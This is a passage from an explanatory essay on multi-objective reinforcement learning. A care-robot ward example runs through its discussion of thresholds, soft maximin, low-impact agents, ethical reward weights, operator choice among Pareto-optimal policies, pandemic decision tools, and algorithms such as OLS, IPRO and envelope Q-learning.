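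The manufacturer wanted a limit for each patient but wrote one for the average. It could instead apply the limit to every decision or to the worst outcomes. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) mentions methods that constrain the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average over a chosen fraction of cases, starting from the worst. Requiring an average of 0.4 for the worst-treated half of patients would rule out the mixture, because every patient in that half scores 0.

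Several limits can also be impossible to meet together. If the hospital demands at least 0.7 on both objectives, the robot cannot meet both limits, and a priority order settles which one should yield. Tercan and Prabhu point out that the order makes no difference as long as the agent can satisfy every limit. An algorithm can therefore start with the most important limit and add the others in turn until they can no longer all be met.

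Skalse and colleagues drop the thresholds and keep the strict order. Their agent maximises the first reward, then maximises the second while holding the first at its maximum. A designer who puts safety first therefore doesn't need to know beforehand how much safety is attainable. They prove that the method converges on the right policy, but one version of the proof requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. On the ward, those actions include insisting until the patient gives in, so the training belongs in a simulator. Skalse and colleagues state that their algorithms do not guarantee safety during learning.

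The same proof requires the tolerance for treating two actions as tied to be smaller than the smallest gap between any two actions' values. Designers generally can't know that gap in advance. For an arbitrary tolerance, Skalse and colleagues show that the eventual loss on the top objective is at most the tolerance divided by 1 − γ. With a tolerance of 0.01 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, small losses at each step could therefore add up to a full point.

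### Soft maximin

Under a threshold, an objective has absolute priority up to a line and none beyond it. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, wanted the priority to fade gradually, partly because a designer may have no good way to choose the line. They started from maximin, the rule that ranks policies by their lowest score and picks a5 on the ward. Maximin ignores every other score, so Smith and colleagues soften it by transforming each objective's value *x* and adding up the results. Their most successful transformation, SFELLA (split-function exp-log loss aversion), is

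$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x+1) & \text{if } x > 0,\\ 1 - e^{-x} & \text{if } x \le 0.\end{cases}$$

A value of 3 adds about 1.4 to the total, while a value of −3 subtracts about 19. The agent can still trade one objective for another, but the penalty for a bad result on either grows very quickly as the result gets worse.

The designer still has to choose the zero point. None of the care robot's raw scores is negative, so the formula's heavy penalty never applies and a2 wins. If the designer sets the zero point at 0.6 for both objectives and measures scores in tenths, a5 wins with 0.69, against −0.11 for a2 and −5.47 for a4. The choice now depends on the zero point and the unit, much as it depended on the threshold before, and they are harder to explain to a nurse.

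### Low-impact agents and the breakable bottles

No designer can list everything a robot should leave undisturbed. Designers therefore give a low-impact agent a general second objective of changing its surroundings no more than the task requires. In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) measured impact with a potential, a score for the state of the environment, and rewarded the agent according to changes in that score. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the difference between the scores of the first and last states, so an agent that puts things back recovers the reward it lost.

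One of their test tasks, which Smith and colleagues reused, is BreakableBottles. The agent delivers bottles from one end of a five-tile strip to the other. It can move left, move right or pick up a bottle, and it can carry two at once. The task ends when it has delivered two. An agent holding two bottles has a 10% chance of dropping one on a tile along the way, and a dropped bottle breaks. The primary reward is 25 for each delivery, minus 1 for each step. The impact reward penalises a bottle on the ground. The researchers also keep a performance score, hidden from the agent, that subtracts 50 for every bottle left on the ground.

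If there is one chance of a break on each of the three middle tiles, carrying two bottles at once breaks a bottle about 27% of the time and lowers expected hidden performance by 13.6 points. Carrying one bottle at a time avoids this risk but takes eight more steps. Carrying two scores higher on the primary reward alone because that reward doesn't count broken bottles.

Smith and colleagues compared SFELLA and several related functions with a plain sum and with a thresholded rule that first secures an acceptable impact score and then maximises the primary reward. They reported that SFELLA learned faster than the thresholded rule. In later trials, they trained each agent for 5,000 episodes and repeated every condition 100 times. By the end, the thresholded agent performed optimally on all four tasks in their original form, and SFELLA matched it on three, including BreakableBottles. The agent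 using the plain sum pursued the primary reward too far. A version with a squared penalty for impact did even worse, because it relies on impact rewards never rising above zero, and in these tasks they did.

The two best rules differed mainly during training. In some runs of BreakableBottles, the thresholded agent's primary score stopped improving around episode 2,000 and caught up only around episode 4,000. Smith and colleagues attribute this to random exploratory moves, which can leave the agent holding two bottles. It cannot put one down, and every route to the destination carries an unacceptable risk of breakage, so it stops doing anything useful. SFELLA keeps moving because it always gives the primary reward some weight.

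The soft rule isn't better in general, since the thresholded agent did better on a task that involved pushing a box out of the way. When the researchers multiplied the impact rewards by factors from 0.01 to 100, SFELLA beat the thresholded rule in five of 16 cases and lost in two. The thresholds had also been tuned to these small grid worlds, so the results are weak evidence of how a threshold would perform if a manufacturer had to guess it.

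Impact is difficult to measure. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) showed that a penalty for side effects can give an agent a reason to prevent any irreversible change, including changes that other agents make. A care robot with such a penalty might try to stop a nurse from opening a sealed drug. Krakovna and colleagues attribute these incentives partly to the baseline state with which the designer compares the present, and partly to the measure of distance from it. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes early results as promising for some side effects, and likewise links the remaining problems to basic design decisions.

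### Weights that guarantee the ethical objective

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues found a way to enforce a priority with an ordinary weighted sum. The designer writes an ethical reward that subtracts 1 for each broken norm and adds at most 1 for praiseworthy actions. An algorithm then calculates the weight this reward needs for every optimal policy to be ethical.

Their example is an agent on its way to work that finds rubbish blocking its path. It can throw the rubbish aside, which may hit a passer-by, or take it to a bin, which is slower. Three policies are best under some weight:

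| Policy | Value for the agent's own goal | Ethical value | Best when the ethical weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws rubbish regardless | 4.67 | −0.5 | below 5.2 |
| Avoids hitting anyone | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
| Uses the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The algorithm takes the policy with the highest ethical value and the runner-up, and solves for the weight *w* at which the first overtakes the second:

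$$0.59 + 0.24\,w > 1.43 + 0.12\,w, \qquad \text{so } w > 7.$$

An agent using a standard learning algorithm learned to use the bin with a weight of 7.1. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues computed the competing policies before setting the weight, instead of adjusting it by trial and error as a designer might. However, the weight fits only the environment in which they computed it.

The guarantee holds if the problem is finite, at least one policy breaks no norms and also earns the most praise possible, and the learner finds the optimum. The method handles only one moral value, whose norms never contradict each other, and Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues leave systems of several values to future work. They set true dilemmas aside, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that such cases have good reasons on every side, so a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a person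 would. The method therefore doesn't address the hard part of the ward example, the conflict between treatment and autonomy, because both are moral values.

The result also depends on what the ethical reward measures. If it is the autonomy score itself, any weight above 0.5 guarantees a2, so the robot always leaves. If it is −1 for any action with autonomy below 0.4, any weight above 0.25 guarantees a4. This second reward is a threshold written as a norm. Weighting the raw scores failed, but this version succeeds because the designer has already decided which losses of autonomy count.

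### Objections and replies

The designer also has to guess the threshold. Raising it from 0.40 to 0.41 moves the robot from a4 to a5 and lowers compliance by 0.15, and the method gives the designer no way to determine which number is right. One argument for thresholds is that people find them easier to discuss than weights. Staff and families can sensibly argue about how often a robot may repeat a reminder, but probably not about whether a weight should be 0.6 or 0.7. This seems right, although making a number easier to criticise does not make it more likely to be correct.

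Strict priority can also ignore enormous gains. Suppose the refused dose treats sepsis, and the only action likely to save the patient scores 0.39 for autonomy, which is below the threshold. The rule rejects that action whatever its benefit. Above the threshold, the rule makes the opposite error and ignores extra autonomy, even though a5 would give 0.3 more than a4 for 0.15 less compliance. Some defenders will accept the rejection of the life-saving action, because they think a right means little if a large enough benefit can override it. Others would set different thresholds for different drugs, but then the designer has to foresee each exception.

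Some soft maximin functions respond to large gains. Smith and colleagues later had agents gather food, drink and gold, and raised the value of the gold sixteenfold. Agents using SFELLA collected about 413 more gold than agents using an older function that levels off for gains, and gave up only a little food and drink. Whether this shows good judgement or too little restraint depends on what the gold represents.

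Priority rules can also disrupt learning. The usual algorithm, thresholded Q-learning, estimates the future value of each action and applies thresholds to those estimates. Tercan and Prabhu use a maze to explain one way this fails. The agent's first objective is to reach a goal, which is the only place that gives a reward, and its second is to avoid bad tiles. With discounting, only the final step into the goal has a value as high as the threshold. Everywhere else the first objective remains unsatisfied, so the agent ignores the bad tiles. Without discounting, every action meets the threshold because the goal stays within reach, so the agent has no reason ever to reach it.

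Estimation errors add to the problem. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues found that noisy value estimates interact badly with non-linear rules for choosing actions. This could happen on the ward, where a4 sits exactly on the threshold. An estimate of 0.39 instead of 0.40 would remove it from consideration and change what the robot does.

Better algorithms partly solve this problem. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Czarnecki, 2018) used slacks instead of fixed thresholds for a self-driving car. Tercan and Prabhu adjust the policy directly. Their method first improves the most important unsatisfied objective, then allows only changes that should not damage the objectives already satisfied. On a maze like the one where thresholded Q-learning fails, four of ten training runs produced a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time. On another maze, where the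 first objective was to avoid bad tiles, seven of ten did. These results show that the problem is solvable, but a manufacturer would want training to succeed more often.

### Operator choice within fixed limits

The designer does not have to settle everything that the limits leave open. A manufacturer could fix the autonomy minimum at 0.4 and let the nurse choose among a4, a5 and a2. If $u_{\text{op}}$ is the nurse's utility function, the robot's problem becomes

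$$\max_{\pi}\ u_{\text{op}}\big(\mathbf{V}(\pi)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_i(\pi) \ge \tau_i \text{ for every protected objective } i.$$

This fits the thresholded order because its last objective has no threshold and can be whatever the operator wants. The limit protects the patient from a hurried nurse but still lets the nurse use what she knows about the drug and the patient. As before, the limit has to apply to each patient.

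How much the nurse can decide depends on where the manufacturer sets the minimum. A minimum of 0.1 rules out only insisting, while one above 0.7 leaves her no option but a2. A manufacturer that sells to many hospitals may therefore prefer a low minimum that each ward can raise but not lower. If the nurse raised it from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, she would get a5.

The type of control also affects which options the nurse can choose. If she had a slider that weighted compliance against autonomy, the robot would jump from a2 to a4 at a weight of about 0.71, because a5 still lies below the line between them. To choose a5, she would have to set a threshold or see the three options. The experiments above cannot show how well she would do with either method, because the researchers fixed the rules before training and no operator took part.

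## The case for letting the operator choose

A nurse who sees a4, a5 and a2 with their scores can pick one without first turning her views into a weight or a threshold. More often, an engineer adjusts a scalar reward by trial and error until the agent behaves acceptably. The case for letting the operator choose starts from five criticisms that Hayes and colleagues make of this practice.

### Five complaints about tuning one reward

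The search for a reward is semi-blind, because an engineer who stops at the first acceptable result has tried only a few rewards and can't tell how much better the others would have been. Hayes and colleagues compare two studies of a wet clutch, in which a controller moves a piston to engage the clutch quickly and smoothly. The first study combined both aims in one reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several utility functions with different settings, and some of the resulting policies were better than those in the first.

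Engineers also make decisions that belong to other people. Suppose a government wants a power system to double its average output. Doubling the weight on output may not achieve this, because results often don't change in proportion to weights. The engineer therefore has to guess both what the government wants and what each change to the reward will do. Hayes and colleagues argue that AI engineers should not bear this responsibility when the decision is important.

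A single number also makes behaviour harder to explain. If a household robot destroys a vase, its owner may ask why it didn't swerve. If the robot has learned only a scalar value, the answer might be that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451. With separate scores, the answer could be that swerving would have cut the chance of hitting the vase to almost zero but raised the chance of running into the family dog by 0.5%. The owner may think the robot overestimated the risk to the dog, which would be an error in its value estimates. Or she may accept the figure but think saving the vase was worth a slightly higher chance of a harmless bump, which would be an error in the utility function. An engineer would have to fix these two errors differently.

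The other two complaints came up in the ward example. Some preferences, like the nurse's rule for two evenings, don't fit a reward that adds up over time, and a single-objective agent needs retraining or updating when people change their minds.

Most of these complaints are about how to optimise, not who should decide. A manufacturer could compute a full set of policies, choose one itself and switch to another when its customers' preferences change. It could even train on a scalar reward and record each objective separately, which would help explain the broken vase. Only the complaint that engineers make other people's decisions requires giving the choice to someone else. Better engineering can't easily answer that complaint, because a more thorough search doesn't give an engineer the authority to decide how much flood risk a town should bear.

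### Six scenarios

Hayes and colleagues describe six situations that call for separate objectives. The first three in the table come from the earlier survey by Roijers and colleagues.

| Scenario | Preferences | What the agent learns | How selection works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown utility function | Unknown during learning, explicit later | A set of policies | A formula picks the best policy |
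| Decision support | Unknown or hard to state | A set of policies | A person looks at the set and picks |
| Known utility function | Known before learning | One policy | No selection stage |
| Interactive decision support | Uncertain at first | One policy | The person's answers guide learning |
| Dynamic utility function | Change over time | A set of policies | The system switches policy when preferences change |
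| Review and adjust | Uncertain, and may change | A set of policies | A person picks, reviews the choice and can revise it |

Switching policies can be expensive even when the new policy is ready. Hayes and colleagues give the example of military purchasing, where a truck may take a week to build and a submarine more than ten years. A new government with different priorities may have to pay for cancelled orders and retrain personnel, so the plan has to account for that cost.

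Interactive decision support involves the person earlier than decision support does. A traveller may find it easy to say how much cost and time matter to her but hard to say how much comfort and reliability do. While the agent is still learning, it shows her possible journeys to rank and uses her rankings to find one policy that suits her. The agent can then avoid working out journeys she would never take. But she ranks journeys before the agent has found all the good options, so a hasty ranking could steer it away from one she would have liked.

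The review-and-adjust approach adds a check before execution. The traveller picks a policy from a finished set, reviews it and can swap it if her priorities have changed, perhaps because she now has an important meeting. The review can also change the problem itself, for example by adding an overlooked objective, and the agent may then need to learn a new set of policies.

### What a reservoir operator sees

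Hayes and colleagues use a water reservoir to illustrate decision support. The operator controls the dam gates at the outlet of a lake. Farmers downstream need water in the irrigation season, so the operator has to store it during winter and spring. People on the shore want the water level to stay within a certain range, because storing more water increases the risk of flooding. Hydropower, navigation and flooding further downstream complicate the decision.

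The worked example has only two objectives, avoiding flooding and meeting the demand for water. A policy sets how much water to release based on how much is in the reservoir. On average, less water flows in than people demand, so the dam has to hold some back for later. After 30 rounds of training, the algorithm produced 50 policies, 11 of which were non-dominated.

An operator would see these 11 results as points on a chart, each with a score for flooding and one for unmet demand. By comparing neighbouring points, she can see how much more flooding she would have to accept to reduce unmet demand by a given amount. She only has to decide which of these results is acceptable, without setting a general exchange rate between flooding and unmet demand.

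The options an operator sees depend heavily on how the algorithm searches. Hayes and colleagues also ran a simpler method 30 times, each time with a different random weighting of the two objectives. Most of the results clustered around −1.0 for flooding and −10.7 for demand. An operator who saw only those results might conclude that she had almost no choice in how to run the reservoir.

The person operating the gates may not be the right one to choose. Hayes and colleagues expect a local council or government to make a collective decision, because the lake matters to so many people. They would also exclude any random policy that might empty the reservoir onto the town below, however good its other outcomes. A designer could fix that limit in advance, as with the autonomy minimum on the ward.

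### Decision tools for epidemics

*Multi-Objective Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control* (Wan, Zhang and Song, 2020) describes an early example of such a tool, designed to help policymakers balance COVID-19 infections against the economic cost of restrictions. The study drew on data from six Chinese cities between 15 January and 13 May 2020 and considered three levels of intervention: few or no official measures, a public health emergency response, and strict closed-off management.

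The tool starts with a model of the disease that divides a city's population into people who can catch it, people who can spread it and people who can no longer do either. The infection rate depends on the level of intervention. Wan and colleagues took their initial estimates from SARS, assumed that the two stricter levels would reduce infections by 80% and 90%, and updated all these figures as new cases came in.

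For each of several weights ω, the tool then searches for the policy π that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \big(\text{new infections}_t + \omega \times \text{economic cost}_t\big)\Big].$$

A higher ω makes economic losses count for more. To keep the policies easy to understand, Wan and colleagues mostly used rules with two thresholds. A city tightens its measures when the number of infectious people passes the first threshold, and again when it passes the second.

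The tool simulates each policy and shows the expected infections and economic costs, with uncertainty bands, so policymakers don't have to decide what ω should be. In a demonstration for Beijing on 10 February 2020, based on 1,000 simulated runs, one sample policy suppressed the disease, another only mitigated it and a third came close to periodic lockdowns. The policymaker compares the forecasts, picks a policy and carries out its current recommendation. In the experiments, the next decision came a week later, when the tool updated its estimates and the policymaker could choose a different trade-off.

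Wan and colleagues tested the tool only in simulation. Its policies generally did better than simple rules, such as imposing the strictest measures whenever the previous day's cases exceeded a fixed number. However, the simulated epidemics came from the same kind of model that the tool used for planning, which gave it an advantage. The tool also did well when the researchers added a stage in which people are infected but not yet contagious, so this advantage probably doesn't explain the whole result.

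The menu still reflected the researchers' choices. They estimated economic losses from the fall in people's movements, an estimate they describe as only an illustration. They counted infections but not deaths, so protecting elderly people would not improve a policy's score unless it reduced total infections. They also used weighted sums to find the policies, so policymakers would never see options like a5 on the ward. Wan and colleagues consider the final choice arguably beyond data-driven methods and suggest letting a committee or citizens discuss or vote on the options.

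Later research has added deaths as a separate objective. In *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL*, Chen and Zilka (2025) trained one preference-conditioned policy to control closures, vaccination and quarantine over 50 days. The policy kept moderate measures in place when it was set to balance health and the economy. When set to suppress infections, it started with strict measures and then eased them. When set to put the economy first, it imposed no measures, and infections and deaths were several times higher.

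This work is also only a simulation, and its economic costs are not calibrated to real ones. The area under the simulated infection curve differed from the recorded one by 29% for the UK and 91% for the US. These errors are far smaller than those of the two other types of simulator tested, which were more than 150 times the recorded area. A minister choosing between two similar policies would still have reason to doubt that the forecasts were accurate enough to distinguish between them.

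A related tool is already available to governments and the public. Imperial College London's *Jameel Institute launches pandemic preparedness decision-making tool DAEDALUS Explore in Singapore* (2026) describes an online dashboard for comparing responses to seven hypothetical pathogens in 67 countries. Users can change policies on travel, schools and vaccines and see simulated effects on health, the economy and education. Policymakers saw a preview in November 2025, and the developers used their feedback to improve how the tool compares scenarios. DAEDALUS Explore has the same purpose as Wan and colleagues' tool, but Imperial presents it as a way to explore strategies and does not mention policies learned by an AI agent. Imperial says the underlying model helps bodies such as the UK Health Security Agency and the Treasury weigh vaccines and other countermeasures. This is evidence of demand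 for such comparisons, but it doesn't show that they lead to better decisions.

Even a tool that keeps objectives separate can combine them in its results. In a sample run for Canada with a pathogen like the 1918 influenza, the Jameel Institute's software reports a total cost of about $739 billion. It can also split this into $720 billion for lost years of life, $19 billion for the economy and $1 billion for education. Lost life accounts for 97% of the total, so the total depends almost entirely on the price someone put on a year of life. A user who compares strategies only by their totals accepts that price, perhaps without noticing.

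### Options that are on a par

The operator's authority and her knowledge of the situation are two reasons to let her choose. The philosopher Ruth Chang gives another reason for involving a person. In *Hard Choices* (2017), she argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par", and argues that choosing between them is hard even for a person who has all the relevant information.

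Suppose that a5 and a2 are on a par. A slight improvement to one of them may not settle which is better, as with the nurse who has no settled view. No utility function that gives each option one number can represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

Two policies can both be on the Pareto front without being on a par. For example, a1 and a5 are both on the front, but the nurse may have no doubt that explaining is better than insisting. A machine therefore can't identify the hard choices from the value vectors alone.

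In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang accepts that machines will make many decisions for people, and doesn't want to limit them to giving advice. She proposes that designers build them to recognise hard choices. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she says the machines should then present those choices to people, who resolve them by committing to an option.

For Chang, committing to an option means more than picking it. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports her example of someone choosing a partner when Harry is on a par with Tom and Dick. By committing to Harry, the person makes him the best one to spend their life with. If they drift into a relationship with him without committing, he remains on a par with the others. A machine might predict which partner the person would commit to, but Chang argues that the prediction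 can't replace the commitment. If the machine acts on its prediction and the person never commits, the machine's values diverge from the person's.

Chang accepts that it can be permissible to flip a coin when people are uncertain, can't compare the options or are working with a vague concept, and a critic can use this concession against her. Much of the difficulty on the ward seems to come from uncertainty and vagueness. The nurse doesn't know whether the patient will listen to an explanation, and "respect for autonomy" is vague about whether a second reminder counts as pressure. If that is all that makes the choice hard, a manufacturer could select a5 for every hospital without making a mistake. Even *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019), which draws on Chang's work, treats uncertainty about values in AI development as a problem of vagueness.

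This reply weakens the claim that a person must make the choice, but it gives no reason to prefer the designer. If either option is permissible, the operator may as well choose, since she has to answer for the result. The number of people one choice affects also matters. Nurses in a hundred hospitals would probably choose differently from one another, whereas a manufacturer's arbitrary choice would apply to every patient in all of them.

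Chang's argument has a more serious problem when the operator chooses for someone else. Choosing a partner or a career mainly shapes the life of the person who commits. On the ward, the nurse would commit to a5, but the patient would have to listen to the robot question his refusal. If commitment is what matters, the argument seems to support asking the patient, at least when he is well enough to decide. An operator can also drift, for example by accepting the first policy listed, and the system would record this as a choice like any other.

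### Objectives that nobody included

The main objection to operator choice is that someone, usually the designer, still has to specify what the vector reward measures, and the operator sees only the results of that decision. If the manufacturer scores compliance and autonomy but not noise, the nurse may choose a4 without learning that repeated reminders wake the people in the next beds.

A missing objective can also remove good options. Suppose the robot could show its explanation silently on a bedside screen, with made-up scores of 0.55 for compliance and 0.65 for autonomy. Speaking the explanation aloud (a5) scores 0.6 and 0.7, so it dominates the screen, and the algorithm discards the screen. If quietness were a third objective, the screen would score higher than a5 on it and would belong on the Pareto front. Discarding a dominated option is therefore safe only if the objectives include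 everything that matters. Once the nurse notices the noise, the manufacturer can score the remaining policies for quietness, but it has to run the search again to recover the screen.

Vamplew and colleagues write that for an agent to reflect the views of everyone it affects, its objectives must cover every aspect that any stakeholder considers relevant. But they report that most algorithms are efficient only with a small number of objectives, and most research uses two to four. One widely used theory of human values would need ten, and Hayes and colleagues mention a study that considered 17 objectives for buying a single tank. Designers therefore have a practical reason to leave out objectives, even ones they know matter.

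Omitted objectives weaken the claim that choosing from a menu of policies puts the operator in charge, but they aren't a reason to return to a scalar reward, which can omit objectives just as easily. Defenders can answer that the operator can correct the menu, and that review and adjust is meant for this.

Hayes and colleagues give the example of an agent that controls traffic in part of a city and treats pollution as one objective. When people inspect a map of the pollution its policies would cause, they find relatively high levels around a school. They then split the objective in two, with one score for overall pollution and another for pollution in sensitive places such as schools and hospitals. The agent can now look for policies that keep traffic away from the school, and the operator can see how much worse those policies do on the other objectives.

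The reviewers found the problem because they looked at a map. The original pollution score could have been the same for a policy that spread fumes evenly and one that concentrated them at the school gate, so a review of the value vectors alone would have missed the difference. But a pollution map wouldn't show problems nobody had measured, such as noise or how hard it has become for children to cross the road. Reviewers might still think of these problems, especially if parents from the school are among them, but they wouldn't find them in the data.

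Review can also fail when the designer has included the right objectives but the scores are wrong. Hayes and colleagues warn that value vectors from reinforcement learning are estimates and can be noisy or systematically biased. The operator may pass over the best policy because its score is too low, or get a worse result than she expected because the chosen policy's score is too high. They recommend testing the policies separately and thoroughly before anyone chooses.

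Those tests may need very many runs to reveal rare disasters. In the reservoir example, Hayes and colleagues ran each policy ten times during training. If a policy had a 1% chance of a catastrophic flood in each run, ten runs would have about a 90% chance of showing no such flood. More runs would help, but only if the simulator includes the kind of storm that causes the flood.

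## How a set of policies is computed

The nurse can choose a5 only if an algorithm has found it. In the reservoir example, randomly chosen weights kept leading to nearly the same result, so a search needs a better way to choose what to try next. It also needs a sound reason to stop, because an operator shown a set of policies will probably assume it includes every important option.

### Optimistic Linear Support

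Optimistic Linear Support (OLS) looks for policies that are best under some weighted sum. It relies on a solver, an ordinary single-objective method that finds the best policy for one fixed set of weights. With *w* as the weight on compliance, the search for the care robot goes as follows:

1. Solve for each objective alone. At *w* = 1 the solver returns a1, and at *w* = 0 it returns a2.
2. Find the weight at which the known policies tie. For a1 and a2 this is *w* = 2/3, where both score 0.667.
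3. Solve at that weight. The solver finds nothing better.
4. Stop, because there are no untried ties, and return a1 and a2.

Plotted against the weight, each policy's score is a straight line, and the best available score at any weight is on the highest line. The weights at which one policy takes over from another as the best are called corner weights. If a new policy beats the known ones at any weight, its lead is greatest at a corner weight or at one of the two ends of the weight range, so it is enough to check those weights.

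Suppose the robot had a sixth action scoring (0.8, 0.8). The solver would have found it in step 3, and it would tie with a2 at *w* = 0.4 and with a1 at *w* = 0.8, giving two more weights to try. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) uses a deep-learning version of OLS that first tries the corner weights with the largest possible improvement, according to an optimistic estimate. At *w* = 2/3, for example, no policy can score above 1 because neither objective can exceed 1, so the possible gain over a1 and a2 is 0.333.

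*Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) proves that, for a finite problem, a related search over corner weights always ends. Such a problem has finitely many deterministic policies and therefore finitely many corner weights, and the algorithm never tries the same weight twice.

On the ward, the nurse doesn't see a5 even though OLS has worked correctly. She might not even see a policy exactly on the line between a1 and a2, such as (0.75, 0.5). That policy would tie for best at *w* = 2/3, but OLS returns what Hayes and colleagues call a convex coverage set, which only has to include one best policy for each weight.

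### Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation

*Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) introduced Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), a method that can also find a3, a4 and a5. IPRO repeatedly sets a minimum for every objective and searches for a policy that exceeds all of these minimums. The list of minimums is called a "referent", and the solver that searches for the policy is called a "Pareto oracle".

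IPRO starts by finding the highest and lowest possible score on each objective. For the care robot, compliance runs from 0.5 to 1 and autonomy from 0 to 1, so the first referent is (0.5, 0). In their experiments, Röpke and colleagues trained the oracle to maximise

$$s_{\mathbf{r}}(\mathbf{v}) = \min_j \lambda_j (v_j - r_j) + \rho \sum_j \lambda_j (v_j - r_j),$$

where **v** is a policy's value vector and **r** is the referent. The first term is the policy's smallest margin over the minimums. The factor λ divides each margin by that objective's range, and the small number ρ gives some credit for the other margins, which prevents a dominated policy from tying for first place. Ignoring ρ, a4 scores 0.4, a5 scores 0.2, a3 scores 0.1, and a1 and a2 score 0. The oracle therefore returns a4.

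This result rules out two regions. Policies worse than a4 on both objectives are not worth having, and no policy can be better on both, because the oracle would have returned it instead. Two rectangles remain, one with more autonomy than a4 and one with more compliance. IPRO takes the larger rectangle first and continues until none is left:

| Search | Must beat (compliance, autonomy) | Result |
|---|---|---|
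| 1 | (0.5, 0) | a4 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.4) | a5 |
| 3 | (0.75, 0) | a3 |
| 4 to 7 | (0.6, 0.4), (0.75, 0.1), (0.5, 0.7), (0.9, 0) | Nothing |

After seven searches, IPRO has found all five actions and shown that there are no others to find. An operator could also steer the search towards the trade-offs that interest her, instead of having IPRO choose rectangles by size.

IPRO also limits how much an operator could lose by stopping early. After the first search, for every policy still missing, there is a known one that is at most 0.25 worse on any objective. This bound never rises as the search continues, and Röpke and colleagues prove that it reaches any tolerance above zero in a finite number of searches.

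The tolerance can determine which policies the nurse sees. In one version of the method, a new policy must beat every minimum by at least the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.15, a4 qualifies, but a5 beats its compliance minimum by only 0.1 and a3 beats its autonomy minimum by only 0.1, so IPRO returns neither. The guarantee still holds for a5, because a2 has more autonomy and only 0.1 less compliance. But the nurse may not accept leaving the patient alone as a substitute for explaining the risk.

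The proof also requires an oracle that finds a suitable policy whenever one exists and correctly reports when none does. Röpke and colleagues used deep reinforcement learning, which can't guarantee this. They added a procedure that corrects an earlier answer when a later result contradicts it. However, if the oracle wrongly reports that a region is empty, the procedure corrects the mistake only if a later search returns a policy from that region.

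IPRO was tested with three learning algorithms, and each experiment was repeated five times. In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine trades the value of treasure against fuel, and the Pareto front has concave parts. IPRO found the whole front in every run with two of the three algorithms, while two methods that use weighted sums missed some policies. In Minecart, which has three objectives and a front designed to suit weighted sums, those two methods came slightly closer to the best known front than IPRO did. IPRO came closest in a robot-arm task with four objectives. It generally needed more training than the other methods because it learns one policy at a time.

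### When random policies shrink the set

If the agent may choose actions at random and only average results matter, the two policies from OLS are enough for the ward. *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) notes that when policies can be random, every policy on the Pareto front is best for some weighted sum. An algorithm can then find the policies at the corners of the front and mix them to produce the rest.

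Individual searches become easier too. Röpke and colleagues explain that when the problem is finite and fully known, a polynomial-time algorithm can find the best random policy that meets a set of minimums. For deterministic policies with memory, finding a Pareto-optimal policy that beats the minimums is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

*How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) gives a further shortcut. It proves that in almost all finite problems, neighbouring corners of the front differ in what the agent does in just one state. If the care robot distinguishes ten patient conditions and has five actions for each, it has about 9.8 million deterministic policies, but only 40 of them differ from a given policy in exactly one condition. The paper's algorithm solves a single-objective problem once to find a first corner, then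 moves from neighbour to neighbour until it has covered the front. The proof assumes that the agent could start in any state.

Li and colleagues also point out that corners alone don't describe the whole front. An algorithm can join neighbouring corners with straight lines when there are two objectives, but with three or more it has to work out which flat surfaces between corners belong to the front, because some mixtures of good policies are dominated.

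A designer who rejects randomness can get some intermediate results by giving the agent a memory. Röpke and colleagues describe a courier that earns (3, 0) for collecting a parcel and (0, 3) for delivering one. Without memory, a deterministic courier always collects or always delivers, which earns (30, 0) or (0, 30) with a discount factor of 0.9. A courier that remembers its last action can alternate and earn about (15.8, 14.2). Alternating works well for parcels but not for a care robot, which would still bully the patient every other evening if it switched between insisting and leaving.

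### Envelope Q-learning

A separate policy for every trade-off takes a lot of training and storage, so many researchers train one preference-conditioned policy instead. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019) developed envelope Q-learning in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*. Its neural network takes the current state and the weights as inputs, and outputs an estimated value vector for each action. For the care robot, this would be ten numbers, two for each of the five actions. The robot takes the action whose pair has the highest weighted sum.

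During training, the algorithm draws new weights for each episode and saves every step the agent takes. The saved reward vectors don't depend on the weights, so it can reuse the same step to train the network for many other weights. If a step with reward **r** leads to state *s*′, the algorithm adjusts the network's estimate towards

$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\,\mathbf{Q}(s', a', \mathbf{w}'),$$

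where **Q** is the network's output. It chooses the next action *a*′ and a set of weights **w**′ together, to make the value of **Q** as high as possible under the weights it is currently training for.

The search over **w**′ lets what the network learns under one trade-off improve its estimates for others. Suppose the network has learned the value of leaving only at a compliance weight of 0.2. At equal weights, its best estimate for the next evening is still a3's (0.9, 0.1), which scores 0.5. A simpler method would use that estimate. Envelope Q-learning also searches the estimates made for other weights and uses (0.5, 1.0) because it scores 0.75 at equal weights.

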